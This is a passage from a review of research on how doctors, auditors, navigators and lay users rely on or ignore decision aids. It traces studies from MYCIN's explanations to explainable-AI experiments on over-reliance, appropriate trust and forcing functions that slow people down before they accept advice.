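Pozen and colleagues developed an instrument that estimates the probability that an emergency room patient has acute ischaemic heart disease, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood. It ran on a programmable calculator and took about 20 seconds to produce an answer. In a trial with 2,320 patients at six hospitals, published in 1984, giving doctors the result cut admissions to coronary care by 30% among patients who turned out not to have the disease, and the doctors missed no more cases than before. But once use of the instrument was optional, doctors used it on only 2.8% of patients (Corey and Merenstein, 1987).

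The 2.8% figure records what doctors did, so it doesn't depend on what they were willing to admit, but it tells us little about their reasons. They may have forgotten the instrument, thought most patients didn't need it, or doubted that it would improve on their judgment. Doctors have also said in surveys that they want programs to explain their advice, and a probability alone gives no explanation.

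Ignorance is also a poor explanation for why many US emergency physicians did not regularly use the Ottawa ankle rules. Doctors can use these rules to decide whether an injured ankle needs an X-ray, based mainly on where the bone is tender and whether the patient can take four steps. Graham and colleagues (2001) surveyed emergency physicians in five countries and found that 96% of those in the United States knew the rules, but only 31% said they used them always or most of the time.

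Surveys like this rely on people's own accounts, and a doctor who has absorbed the rules may apply them without counting that as using them. Ignoring the rules also doesn't necessarily make a doctor less accurate. The rules are meant to prevent unnecessary X-rays, and a doctor who X-rays every ankle will miss very few fractures. The extra X-rays mean longer waits for patients and more expense for whoever pays, while a missed fracture may bring the doctor a complaint or a lawsuit. Doctors' neglect of the rules is therefore weaker evidence of algorithm aversion than the auditors' neglect of a bond-rating aid, because that aid would have made the auditors' ratings more accurate.

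### Drug alerts that doctors override

Doctors who prescribe electronically may get unrequested warnings from the software about an allergy, a duplicate drug or a dangerous combination. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

An alert can be technically correct and still not useful. It may warn about two drugs that the patient has taken together safely for years, or about a recorded "allergy" that was an upset stomach. Override rates alone therefore don't show that doctors ignore good advice, although they are often presented as evidence of it. To judge an override, researchers have to look at the patient's record.

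In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode 52.6% of about 157,000 alerts. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about 53% appropriate. These figures imply that for every 100 alerts, doctors rightly rejected about 28 and wrongly rejected about 25. The share of appropriate overrides ranged from 92% for allergy alerts to 12% for warnings about patients with poor kidney function, so doctors can override two kinds of alert equally often but be right far more often about one than the other.

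Doctors who see many useless allergy warnings may start to dismiss all warnings quickly, including those about kidneys. In Lee and See's terms, their trust would lack specificity. Removing the poor warnings might solve this, since urging doctors to pay more attention to every warning would also lead them to accept more bad advice.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

Accident reports provide most of the evidence on what happens when professionals follow a faulty system for many hours. In June 1995, soon after the Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS unit began to estimate the ship's position from its speed and heading. It gave a brief alarm and displayed "DR", for dead reckoning, in small type. The autopilot steered by these estimates as if they were real positions, so it stopped correcting for wind and current.

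The officers regularly plotted the ship's position from the same GPS unit, but did not compare it with the Loran-C, a separate, working radio-navigation system on the bridge. As the ship approached the coast, an officer reported passing a buoy he had not seen, because the GPS indicated that the ship had reached it. About 34 hours after leaving port, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, some 17 miles off course. In its 1997 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the officers' over-reliance on the automation, but also their training, the design of the bridge equipment and the procedures for using it.

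The officer with the buoy resembles the pilots who "remembered" signs of an engine fire. The case also shows that trained people can miss a failure for more than a day, whereas the flight experiments lasted minutes.

But investigators study a voyage because it ended badly, so the case can't show how common or how dangerous the crew's behaviour was. Suppose officers on nine ships out of ten never compared GPS with a second system. Then about nine groundings in ten would involve officers who hadn't compared them, even if the habit had no effect on safety. To estimate the risk, investigators would need to know how often crews who arrived safely also failed to compare the two systems, and how many groundings GPS has prevented, which accident reports don't record.

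Knowing the outcome also makes the warning signs look more obvious. An investigator knows that the letters "DR" mattered, but the officers saw them among many other symbols on a display that had been reliable for years.

### Why professionals both ignore aids and follow their errors

Experiments, records of use and accident reports all show that training and experience do not prevent professionals from ignoring good advice or following bad advice. The findings seem to differ on which mistake is more common. Records of optional aids mostly show professionals leaving them unused, while the ECG and mammogram studies show professionals following errors. Part of the explanation is that professionals decide separately whether to seek advice and what to do with advice they have seen. The emergency-room instrument required a doctor to stop and enter data, whereas the ECG interpretation was already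 on the page. A doctor who does not think an aid is worth 20 seconds may still be swayed by its answer when reading it takes no extra effort.

Drug alerts show that people don't necessarily follow advice just because they see it. An alert usually arrives after the doctor has chosen a drug, so following it means changing that choice. An ECG interpretation can arrive before the doctor has formed an opinion. The two kinds of advice also differ in how often they are useful, so timing may not be the main reason doctors respond to them differently. To test the effect of timing, an experiment would have to give doctors the same advice either before or after they made up their minds.

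The same doctors can also make both mistakes on the same task. In Goddard's own experiment, 26 British general practitioners each wrote prescriptions for 20 imaginary patients, saw a computer's advice and could then change their prescriptions. The advice was right 70% of the time. The doctors got 50.4% of the prescriptions right before the advice and 58.3% after it. They changed a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of cases and a right prescription to a wrong one in 5.2%.

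Goddard chose at random which scenarios came with wrong advice, so about half of the doctors' first answers should have been right before either kind of advice. On that assumption, doctors received right advice after a wrong first answer about 181 times, and they corrected the answer 68 times, or 38%. They received wrong advice after a right first answer about 79 times, and they switched to a wrong answer 27 times, or 34%. The doctors rejected most of the corrections they needed, yet they gave up right answers almost as readily as wrong ones. If they had followed all the advice, they would have got 70% right, but they would also have written a wrong prescription every time the computer recommended one.

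## First tests of explanation, in expert systems and detection aids

By the early 1970s, designers of medical programs knew that a program could give good advice and still go unused. Many hoped that doctors would accept the advice if the program could explain it. An explanation is information about why an aid gave its output, or about why and when it may err. In principle, it could make doctors less likely to ignore right advice or follow wrong advice, because they could judge whether the reasons behind the advice were good.

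Anthony Gorry, whose group at MIT had written a program that advised on kidney failure, argued in 1973 that even a program that made good decisions had to show its steps and facts in terms doctors could understand and correct, if experts were to use and improve it. The essay greatly influenced the Stanford team that built MYCIN, an expert system that identified the bacteria behind serious infections and recommended drugs. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team's own history of this work, describes how MYCIN's explanations began as a tool for programmers. To help them find faults, one command displayed the code for the rule the program was currently using. The team then realised that an English version would tell doctors why the program was asking a question.

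The team eventually had five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Debugging and persuasion have opposing aims, since debugging means finding the program's errors and persuasion means convincing people that it is right. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), who worked on the same project, put examining the program's reasoning for errors first among the functions of an explanation, but also noted that researchers valued explanations for encouraging acceptance.

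### What MYCIN could explain

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It searched for if-then rules that could achieve the goal and prompted the doctor for the facts those rules needed. It kept a record of every goal, every rule it tried and the reason any rule failed, as Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. A doctor who typed WHY in response to a question saw the rule that needed the answer and the goal it served. Typing HOW showed the rules or answers that had established a fact.

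In their example, MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established: a stain test was negative, the organism is rod-shaped, and it can live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, a rule gives "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8 out of 1, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. If the doctor types WHY again, the program displays the next goal up, which is to identify the organism itself. The doctor can also type HOW to see the basis for a finding. For the finding about oxygen, the program cites another rule, and for the stain result, it displays "You said so" and the number of the question.

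That last answer could be the most useful, because a doctor who had typed the wrong result would find the mistake. The explanations also matched what the program did. MYCIN's programmers had built its rules from about 60 standard parts, each with an English template, so the program could translate the rule it was using into English.

But MYCIN could not explain why a rule was true. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, William Clancey points out that its explanations consisted entirely of rules and goals. A doctor could learn that one rule linked infections caught outside hospital to the Enterobacteriaceae, but not why the link was reasonable. This would matter more to a student, who might have no way to tell a sound rule from a bad one, than to a specialist who already knew the reason.

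### What doctors said they required

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, asked 146 doctors what they would demand of a program that gave medical advice. Of these, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 came from a group of 149 doctors who were on Stanford's medical faculty or practised nearby, of whom 41% replied. The doctors rated 15 possible requirements from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The table shows some of the averages.

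| The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its decisions to doctors | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| simulate doctors' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

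Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, even if it was impressively accurate. They recommended that a program justify its advice "in terms that are understandable and persuasive".

The table doesn't establish that doctors cared more about explanations than about accuracy, because the accuracy items described a program that *never* erred. A doctor can reject that demand as unrealistic and still care a great deal how often a program errs. No item covered a lower standard, such as being as accurate as a specialist. Doctors could also agree in a questionnaire that a program should explain itself without having to spend time in a clinic reading its explanations.

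Results from the course hinted that people's demands of a program are separate from their willingness to use one. Half of those attending filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. Their average demand had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, but the number of medical uses of computers they found acceptable had barely changed, from 5.8 to 6.0 out of 8. Teach and Shortliffe also advised designers to fit programs into doctors' existing routines, so that they took no extra time. MYCIN offered better explanations than most programs of its day, but it never entered routine clinical use.

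### Explanations that made advice more acceptable

For years, designers had little evidence that explanations changed what people thought of a program's advice. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested this with 20 practising auditors, who evaluated the conclusions of a simulated auditing expert system. The system offered three kinds of explanation. A *trace* lists the steps that led to the conclusion. A *justification* gives the reasoning or evidence behind a step. A *strategy* describes the overall plan the system followed.

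Suppose such a system concludes that a company has set aside too little money to cover customers' unpaid bills. A trace might show that these bills had grown by 30% and sales by 5%, and that a rule links this pattern to the conclusion. A justification would add that when unpaid bills grow much faster than sales, customers are probably paying late, and some will never pay. A strategy might show that the system checks for unusual changes in the accounts before looking for their causes.

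Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's conclusions, and justifications changed their attitudes most. MYCIN's WHY and HOW provided traces and some of the strategy but lacked justifications, the most convincing kind of explanation in this experiment. Because only 20 auditors took part, the ranking of the three kinds is less certain than the finding that explanations increased acceptance.

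Ye and Johnson measured how explanations changed people's beliefs about the conclusions. They expected their findings to apply to other fields where decisions are high-stakes and hard to check. People in such fields especially need good reasons, but they also have trouble noticing when a convincing reason supports a wrong conclusion.

Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl asked a similar question about entertainment in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000). They studied MovieLens, a website that used the ratings of people with similar tastes to predict how much a user would like a film. Users normally saw these predictions without an explanation. In the first experiment, 78 users imagined that they had a free evening and that MovieLens had recommended a film. They saw the recommendation presented in 21 ways, including two with no extra information, and rated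 from 1 to 7 how likely they were to see the film each time.

The most persuasive explanation was a simple bar chart that grouped the ratings of similar users into good, neutral and bad. It scored 5.25 on average, compared with about 4.5 for the presentations without extra information. A statement that MovieLens had been right for the user 80% of the time did almost as well, at 5.19. More detail about how the program worked did not necessarily make its advice more attractive, since a more complex graph, which also showed how similar each of the other users was, scored only 4.36.

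The experiment tested whether people would go to the film, but people gain nothing from being persuaded to see a bad one. Herlocker and his colleagues recognised this, and in a second experiment they asked people who used MovieLens with and without explanations about the films they later saw. Most people who had explanations liked and wanted to keep them, but the researchers could not establish that explanations led to better choices.

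### People who accepted every wrong answer

An explanation can expose a mistake only if people read it. Dijkstra used a theory of persuasion, the elaboration likelihood model, to study why people agree with an expert system's wrong advice. According to this theory, people sometimes weigh a message's arguments and sometimes respond to simpler cues, such as who sent it. Of the 71 people in the comparison, 36 agreed with the wrong advice every time, and 35 disagreed at least once.

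Participants who always agreed with the advice reported less mental effort, remembered less and found the cases easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and simply trusted the system. The memory scores support this better than the other measures, since people who agree with advice for any reason may look back on a case as easy. But the participants' own behaviour determined which group they were in, so the comparison can't show that making people study the advice would have led them to reject it.

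Agreement with wrong advice also cannot show, by itself, how well people used the system. Some of the 35 may have spotted particular errors, while others may have distrusted everything it recommended. To tell them apart, an experimenter would also need to see how they responded to correct advice.

The form of an explanation may also discourage people from studying it. MYCIN explained itself in if-then rules. In the experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues, rules of this kind made a problem seem easier when they were labeled as an expert system's. One doctor might use such rules to check each step, while another might get the impression that no checking is needed.

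### Telling people why an aid might err

MYCIN explained the reasons for its advice. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, tested an explanation that warned people about an aid's weaknesses. They found that the warning could make people trust the aid too much, even though it seems a more promising way to prevent this than explaining the reasons for advice.

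The researchers ran three studies in which students at Cameron University looked for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an automated aid, as in the group's 2002 experiments. They examined how the aid's reliability was related to students' trust in it and reliance on it.

Students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable before they saw it make mistakes. After seeing it err, they distrusted even reliable aids, much as people later turned against Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting model. As a possible remedy, Dzindolet and colleagues told some students why the aid might err. They explained that it reported a soldier when it detected human-like shapes, which other things, such as the shading of a tree, sometimes have.

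Students who had an explanation for the aid's errors trusted it and relied on it more than students who had seen errors without one. This was an improvement when the aid was reliable, because it corrected an overreaction to a few mistakes. But the explanation also raised trust and reliance when the aid's performance did not warrant them.

This is troubling partly because the explanation gave a cause for the aid's errors but not their frequency. It would fit an aid that mistakes shadows for soldiers on one slide in 20 as well as one that does so on one slide in three. Students who had watched the aid perform already had better evidence of its reliability than the explanation could provide, so the explanation gave them little reason to raise their estimate.

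Knowing the cause of an error can still be useful if people can recognise the conditions that produce it. A student who saw that a branch's shadow had set off the aid could reject its answer on that slide and trust it on others. That would be hard with only a brief view of a camouflaged figure, and students who could see clearly what had set off the aid would hardly have needed it. The explanation also covered only false alarms, not why the aid might miss a soldier who was there, so it didn't help with slides on which the aid reported nothing.

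The explanation may have changed how students interpreted the errors. An unexplained mistake on an apparently simple slide might suggest that the machine is broken or works at random, whereas a reason makes the mistake look like one that any sensible observer might make. This would make students more forgiving of every aid, including those that did not deserve it. That interpretation fits the finding that unwarranted trust also rose, though the finding does not establish what the students were thinking.

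Suppose a student is right on 80% of slides when working alone. An explanation that persuades the student to rely entirely on an aid raises accuracy by 10 points if the aid is right 90% of the time, but lowers it by 20 points if the aid is right 60% of the time. Trust increases equally in both cases, so a questionnaire about trust could not show whether the explanation helped or hurt accuracy.

Explanations do not always preserve trust after a mistake. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes a later study in which people's confidence in a robot fell after it made a mistake, even when it showed them its reasoning. The robot showed its reasoning as it acted, while Dzindolet and colleagues told their students why errors occur in general, so the two studies may have tested quite different things. A change in trust alone does not show, in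 either study, whether people could tell right advice from wrong.

### Why acceptance is a poor measure of help

The accuracy formula from the start, *a*·*f* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*), makes the difficulty precise. Here *a* is the aid's accuracy, and *f* and *w* are the shares of its right and wrong advice that people follow. If an explanation changes *f* by Δ*f* and *w* by Δ*w*, the change in people's accuracy on yes/no questions is

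*a*·Δ*f* − (1 − *a*)·Δ*w*.

A purely persuasive explanation raises *f* and *w* by the same amount. An explanation that helps people judge the advice raises *f*, lowers *w*, or does both. The table compares the two kinds for aids that are right 70% and 40% of the time.

| Explanation | *f* | *w* | Advice accepted, 70% aid | Accuracy, 70% aid | Accuracy, 40% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
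| Persuasive | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Helpful for judging advice | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

With the 70% aid, people accepted 84% of the advice when given the persuasive explanation and 72% when given the other. An experimenter who recorded only acceptance would therefore choose the persuasive explanation, even though the other made people far more accurate. An experimenter who used only right advice would find that people followed 90% of it with either explanation and would conclude that the two worked equally well. Using only wrong advice, as Dijkstra did, measures *w* but cannot identify people who reject all advice.

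Recording accuracy as well would not solve the problem, because the same persuasive explanation raises accuracy by eight points when the aid is right 70% of the time and lowers it by four points when the aid is right 40% of the time. To measure an explanation's effect, an experimenter has to include both right and wrong advice and report the results for each separately.

Ye and Johnson's experiment and the first MovieLens experiment therefore show that explanations can persuade people, an open question at the time. Acceptance matters when people aren't using an accurate aid. But measuring acceptance doesn't show whether people would have accepted a wrong conclusion as readily with an equally good explanation. Dzindolet and colleagues compared warranted with unwarranted reliance, and found the side effect that a study of a reliable aid alone would have missed.

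Paul Lehner and colleagues had reached a related conclusion by theoretical argument in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* They showed that people can do worse with an aid than without it, even when the aid alone would significantly outperform them. Unless people can tell when they or the aid are likely to be wrong, they do better to routinely follow its advice or routinely ignore it than to consider each piece of advice.

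For example, if someone is right 70% of the time alone and defers at random to an 80%-accurate aid in half of all cases, they will be right 75% of the time. An explanation that only makes them defer more often can bring them closer to 80%, but they can't do better than the aid unless they know when to overrule it.

### Designing for appropriate trust

Lee and See concluded in their 2004 review that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They noted that people respond socially to computers and that wording alone can make a program more appealing. Dominant people tended to prefer programs that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive people preferred "Perhaps you should do this". Matching the phrase to the person might increase acceptance without making the advice any better.

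They advised designers to show the automation's past performance and to reveal its intermediate results in a form operators could understand. Designers should also simplify how it works where possible, and make clear its purpose and the range of situations it can handle. Training should cover its expected reliability as well as how it works.

This combination addresses the weakness in the explanation that Dzindolet and colleagues tested, from which students learned something about how the aid worked but not how often it failed. A display of past performance would give people a reason to trust a good aid and to doubt a bad one. The MovieLens statement about past accuracy was such a display, but everyone in the experiment saw a favourable figure, so the results don't show whether a poor record would have put people off.

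Intermediate results could also help people judge a particular case, which gave MYCIN's HOW command an advantage over a general warning. A doctor who saw that the program's conclusion rested on a stain test could compare the test result the program used with the laboratory report. Whether the two matched gave the doctor a specific reason to keep or reject the conclusion. But the doctor would still have to type HOW, read the answer and fetch the report, and about half of Dijkstra's participants seem to have made much less effort than that.

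## Explainability experiments and the shift from acceptance to appropriate reliance

MYCIN could explain its advice because people had written its rules, with an English version of each. By the 2010s, many new decision aids learned from examples instead. A neural network that sorts photographs contains millions of numbers but no rules that a doctor could read, so computer scientists had to find other ways to explain what it did. Researchers in this field, called explainable AI, initially hoped that explanations would lead people to trust and use good models. Within about five years, they were measuring how often explanations led people to follow bad advice.

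### An argument from trust

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, a popular method for explaining a model's predictions. They argued that people will not use a model or a prediction they don't trust, and that trust in either depends on understanding how the model behaves. A doctor who can see which symptoms led a program to diagnose flu can use their own knowledge to accept or reject the diagnosis.

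LIME explains one prediction at a time. Suppose a model has decided that an online post is about atheism. LIME makes many copies of the post with random words missing and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum of words to the results, and copies that resemble the original count most. Formally, it searches a family of simple models for the explanation *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*ₓ) + Ω(*g*),

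where *f* is the model, *x* is the case, *L* is how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*, *π*ₓ defines what counts as near, and Ω is how complicated *g* is. The user sees a short list of words with weights. The list describes the model only in the neighbourhood of that case, and even there it is an approximation, whereas MYCIN displayed the rule it was using.

Such a list can expose a bad model. One classifier separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on test data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the posts' headers. To test whether people would notice this kind of flaw, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the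 classifier before they saw explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. The students didn't judge a good classifier, so the test can't show whether explanations would also have lowered trust in one.

In another test, people without expertise in machine learning compared two text classifiers, one of which was better. The worse classifier scored higher on the original test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but much lower on new data (57.3% against 69.0%). With explanations, people were good at picking the better one, although the original test scores alone would have led them to reject it.

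In these tests, people judged a whole model. A person using a decision aid usually has to judge a single recommendation, which Ribeiro and colleagues recognised as a separate problem. They had weaker evidence that explanations would help with it. They cited the MovieLens experiment and the 2003 soldier-detector study by Dzindolet and colleagues to show that explanations can increase acceptance, but did not mention that the explanation in the 2003 study had also raised trust in detectors that didn't warrant it. The paper's 29 references include nothing on MYCIN or on automation bias in simulated flight.

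Also in 2016, the US defence research agency DARPA announced a programme on explainable AI to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Lee and See had made appropriate trust the goal of design in 2004, but the similar wording is weak evidence that they influenced the programme. Citations of their work, which are better evidence of influence, became more frequent in the user studies that followed.

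### A flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms

Some researchers thought it would be better to use a model simple enough to show in full. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that added up a flat's features, each multiplied by a weight. The experimenters randomly varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants could see the weights. Every version made the same predictions for the flats used to compare the groups, so any difference in behaviour came from how the experimenters presented the model.

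In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights followed theirs. On ordinary flats, all the groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions.

The most surprising result came from a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so two extra bathrooms in the same space raised its prediction by $700,000. People who could see the weights had the information to notice this mistake, yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

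In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had kept people from noticing the odd flat, but they also saw another possible cause. In the first two experiments, people had to guess the model's prediction before they saw it. Those who could see the weights guessed well, so for the odd flat they had just entered a price that was far too high, which may have influenced their own estimate.

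The fourth experiment dropped this guessing step, and visible weights still made people worse at correcting the model. Half the participants saw a red message warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, visible weights made no significant difference. This fits the idea that people had overlooked the bathrooms, although the message also gave a strong hint about what was wrong with the prediction.

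The third experiment measured weight of advice, and the paper cites Logg's work as an earlier use of that measure with algorithms. The experimenters also placed the odd flats last because earlier research had found that people trust a model less after seeing it err. Participants gave the same predictions about as much weight whether they were attributed to a "human expert" or to a model. Logg had found that people gave more weight to the algorithm, but her participants had less experience of the advice.

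### Confidence scores compared with explanations

A model can also output an estimate of how likely it is to be right about a particular case. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) compared these estimates with explanations. They distinguished raising people's trust from calibrating it case by case, and cited Lee and See on trust and Dietvorst and colleagues on algorithm aversion.

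In the first experiment, 72 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age, occupation and marital status. They gave their own answer and then decided whether to use the AI's. Half of them also saw the AI's confidence score, which showed how often it was right about similar people, for example eight times out of ten. These people switched to the AI's answer more often when the score was above 80%, while those who did not see the score switched about equally often at every confidence level.

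Better calibration did not make people more accurate. Their own answers were right 65% of the time and the AI's 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. If an AI is right 55% of the time on its least certain cases and a person is right 52% of the time, the person has good reason to doubt the AI but will still be right more often by following it.

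The second experiment replaced the confidence score with a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. The chart did not affect when people switched, but only nine people saw it, too few to rule out a useful effect. Such a chart might fail because it could show marriage as the main reason to expect a high income whether the prediction was confident or uncertain. To see that the prediction was uncertain, people would have had to notice that the bars for and against it nearly cancelled out.

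*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) also found that AI help without explanations slightly raised people's confidence in their decisions, but it found no evidence that adding explanations raised it further.

### When people and the AI are about equally accurate

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a weakness in studies that had found benefits from explanations. They listed eight in which people did better with an AI that explained itself, and in every one the AI alone would have done better still. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI 74.6%. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them follow it more often will also make them more accurate.

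They therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Everyone with AI help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for reviews and a short argument written by a person for logic questions. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, and those judging reviews earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not do by copying the AI.

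People judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, which was better than people or the AI alone. When the AI also highlighted words to explain its answer, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in the other two tasks either. They tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. The exception was book reviews, where highlighting the words behind the AI's answer made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people could see the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help.

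The accuracy formula shows how a change in reliance can leave overall accuracy almost the same. With *a* = 0.84, it becomes

final accuracy = 0.84*f* + 0.16(1 − *w*).

Suppose that people who saw only the confidence score followed 95% of the AI's right recommendations. To reach 89% accuracy, they must have followed 42.5% of its wrong ones. Now suppose that explanations raised this rate, *f*, to 0.97. If accuracy was then 88%, people must have followed about 59% of the wrong recommendations. The table applies these figures to the 50 beer reviews. The accuracy totals come from Bansal and colleagues, but the rates at which people followed right and wrong advice are only illustrative.

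| | Confidence only | Confidence and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, out of 42 | 39.9 | 40.7 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 8 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Correct answers, out of 50 | 44.5 | 44.0 |
| Share of all recommendations accepted | 87% | 91% |

Accuracy barely changes in this example, but people catch fewer of the AI's errors.

People's written comments suggest why explanations didn't help them catch more errors. In a sample of these comments, 42% of those who had explanations said they used them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning, fewer than the 9% who used them to read faster. Explanations written by people were also more popular but no more effective. For beer reviews, 70% of people with the most popular version found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but they were not significantly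 more accurate.

### Borrowed terms and repeated discoveries

Bansal and colleagues took the idea of appropriate reliance from Lee and See, whom they cite, but their 83 references include neither the 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues nor the automation-bias experiments of the 1990s. They wrote that, to their knowledge, theirs were the first large-scale studies to show explanations increasing agreement with wrong advice in complete decision tasks. That may be true of the scale and the tasks, but the 2003 study had already found the same pattern. Bansal and colleagues do cite the 2016 paper on LIME, which cites the 2003 study.

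The work on confidence scores is more clearly connected to earlier research. Zhang and colleagues describe their result as consistent with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, who showed users of a decision aid how its confidence changed. For automation bias, they cite a 2004 paper by the engineer Mary Cummings.

By the early 2020s, explainable AI researchers had made over-reliance a standard measure. They usually report it as the rate at which people follow wrong advice, which is *w* in the accuracy formula. Under-reliance, the rate at which people reject correct advice, is 1 − *f*. Measuring over-reliance improved on the many earlier experiments that recorded only trust or acceptance, although *w* is hard to interpret without *f*.

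### Making people decide or wait first

If people don't examine explanations, designers can try to make them think before they accept the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed this approach from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt quick judgments. They wrote that they knew of no interventions designed to reduce over-reliance on AI that had worked in experiments. Psychologists had tried several interventions with automated aids in simulated flight. The word "Verify" had little effect, but accountability reduced errors in one experiment.

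In the new experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals. They had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and then a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both, and was right about the first ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, and a careful user could notice that this ingredient was missing from the list of those it had found on the plate.

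Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. The table combines these three slower designs because their results did not differ significantly. The last row is approximate because it is inferred from the other rows and the AI's 75% accuracy.

| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Slower designs |
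|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The slower designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. People's accuracy seems to have risen by about 19 points when the AI was wrong and fallen by about five when it was right, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, the slower designs would lower their overall accuracy by between two and three points. With an AI that was right half the time, the designs would raise it by about seven. Whether to slow people down therefore depends on how accurate the AI is and how serious each kind of mistake is.

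When the AI was wrong, people using the slower designs still did much worse than people with no AI. The experiment also can't show what the explanations contributed, because everyone who received AI advice received explanations too.

Buçinca and colleagues found that the less people trusted and liked the system, the better they did when it was wrong. Users also found the slower designs more complex, although their average ratings of trust and preference did not differ significantly between the two kinds of design. A company that chose a design based on what users said they liked could end up with one that made them more likely to follow the AI's errors.

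The researchers also checked whether the benefits went mainly to people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, only those people improved significantly at the full task of choosing both ingredients. But at choosing which ingredient to remove, they gained 21 points and everyone else gained 17. The evidence that slower designs widen the gap between these groups therefore depends largely on the harder, two-ingredient measure.

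### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people ignore explanations when checking them takes too much effort. In many experiments, reading the explanation was about as much work as doing the task, which would give people little reason to change what they do.

A simplified version of their account compares the benefit of checking with its cost. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *p* the accuracy a person would reach by checking, *V* the value of a right answer and *c* the cost of the effort. Checking is worthwhile if

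(*p* − *a*)*V* > *c*.

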